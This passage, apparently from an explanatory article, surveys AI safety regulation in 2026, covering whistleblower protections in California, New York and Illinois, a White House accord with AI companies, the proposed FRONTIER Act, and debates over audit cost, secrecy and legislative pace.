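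If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The whistleblower protection doesn't cover employees who take their concerns to an outside evaluator or a journalist. The October dismissals at OpenAI show why this matters. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, so it wouldn't protect outside experts like those who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. These provisions also don't cover engineers who work only on the product, although California's general whistleblower law may help them.

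New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel much like California's and lets covered employees use a state hotline. In the EU, the general whistleblower law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

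On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ABC News quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson calling its commitments "voluntary". Trump said the accord was "morally" binding when asked whether it was binding.

The accord creates no penalty for companies that exaggerate their testing and gives officials no right to see company records. If a company without an external auditor told customers that it followed the accord, the FTC could still examine that statement like any other factual claim.

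Congress has considered stronger rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to publish model cards, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

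*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A related draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, but leave general consumer-protection laws in place. Passing such a package soon could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one began, but suits like California's could probably continue.

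Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law in July 2025. It would make the largest developers publish a safety framework and system cards, protect whistleblowers, and make it illegal for a company to lie about following its framework. SB 53 now has similar requirements, and neither it nor the proposal would make a company record how long it tested. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, aims to preserve the ability to shut systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*), so it would do little to verify past testing.

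### Cost, secrecy and pace

California and New York define the main terms almost identically, and both accept a system card in place of a separate report. This reduces the burden of filing similar documents in several states, which companies can fairly complain about. The most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brundage and his co-authors estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. At $1 million a year, an audit would cost the smallest covered company around 0.2% of its revenue. Staff time would add to that, probably more at a company with messy records.

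The objection about secrecy is stronger, since a full test report could help attackers and rivals. The state laws therefore allow redactions, and Illinois lets the auditor see what the public can't. This protects secrets fairly well, but readers have to trust the auditor. California and New York also keep the summaries of risks from internal use confidential, so the public will learn little from them about models that only employees can use.

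Critics disagree about whether lawmakers are moving too fast or too slowly. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without such standards would "breed distrust", as Citizen Portal reported. A safety group, by contrast, complained that the June draft in Congress did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

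Both complaints have some merit. A bad register could make weak auditors look official, but California has until 2028 to develop criteria for its designated verifiers and until 2029 to build a register, and companies may release many new models in the meantime. Cases under general laws can start sooner. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, although a judgment could take years.

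Another risk is that companies will say less. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces that risk, and large developers must still publish their assessments and results. But nothing requires them to mention six months, so a cautious lawyer who couldn't find records to support that claim would probably remove it.
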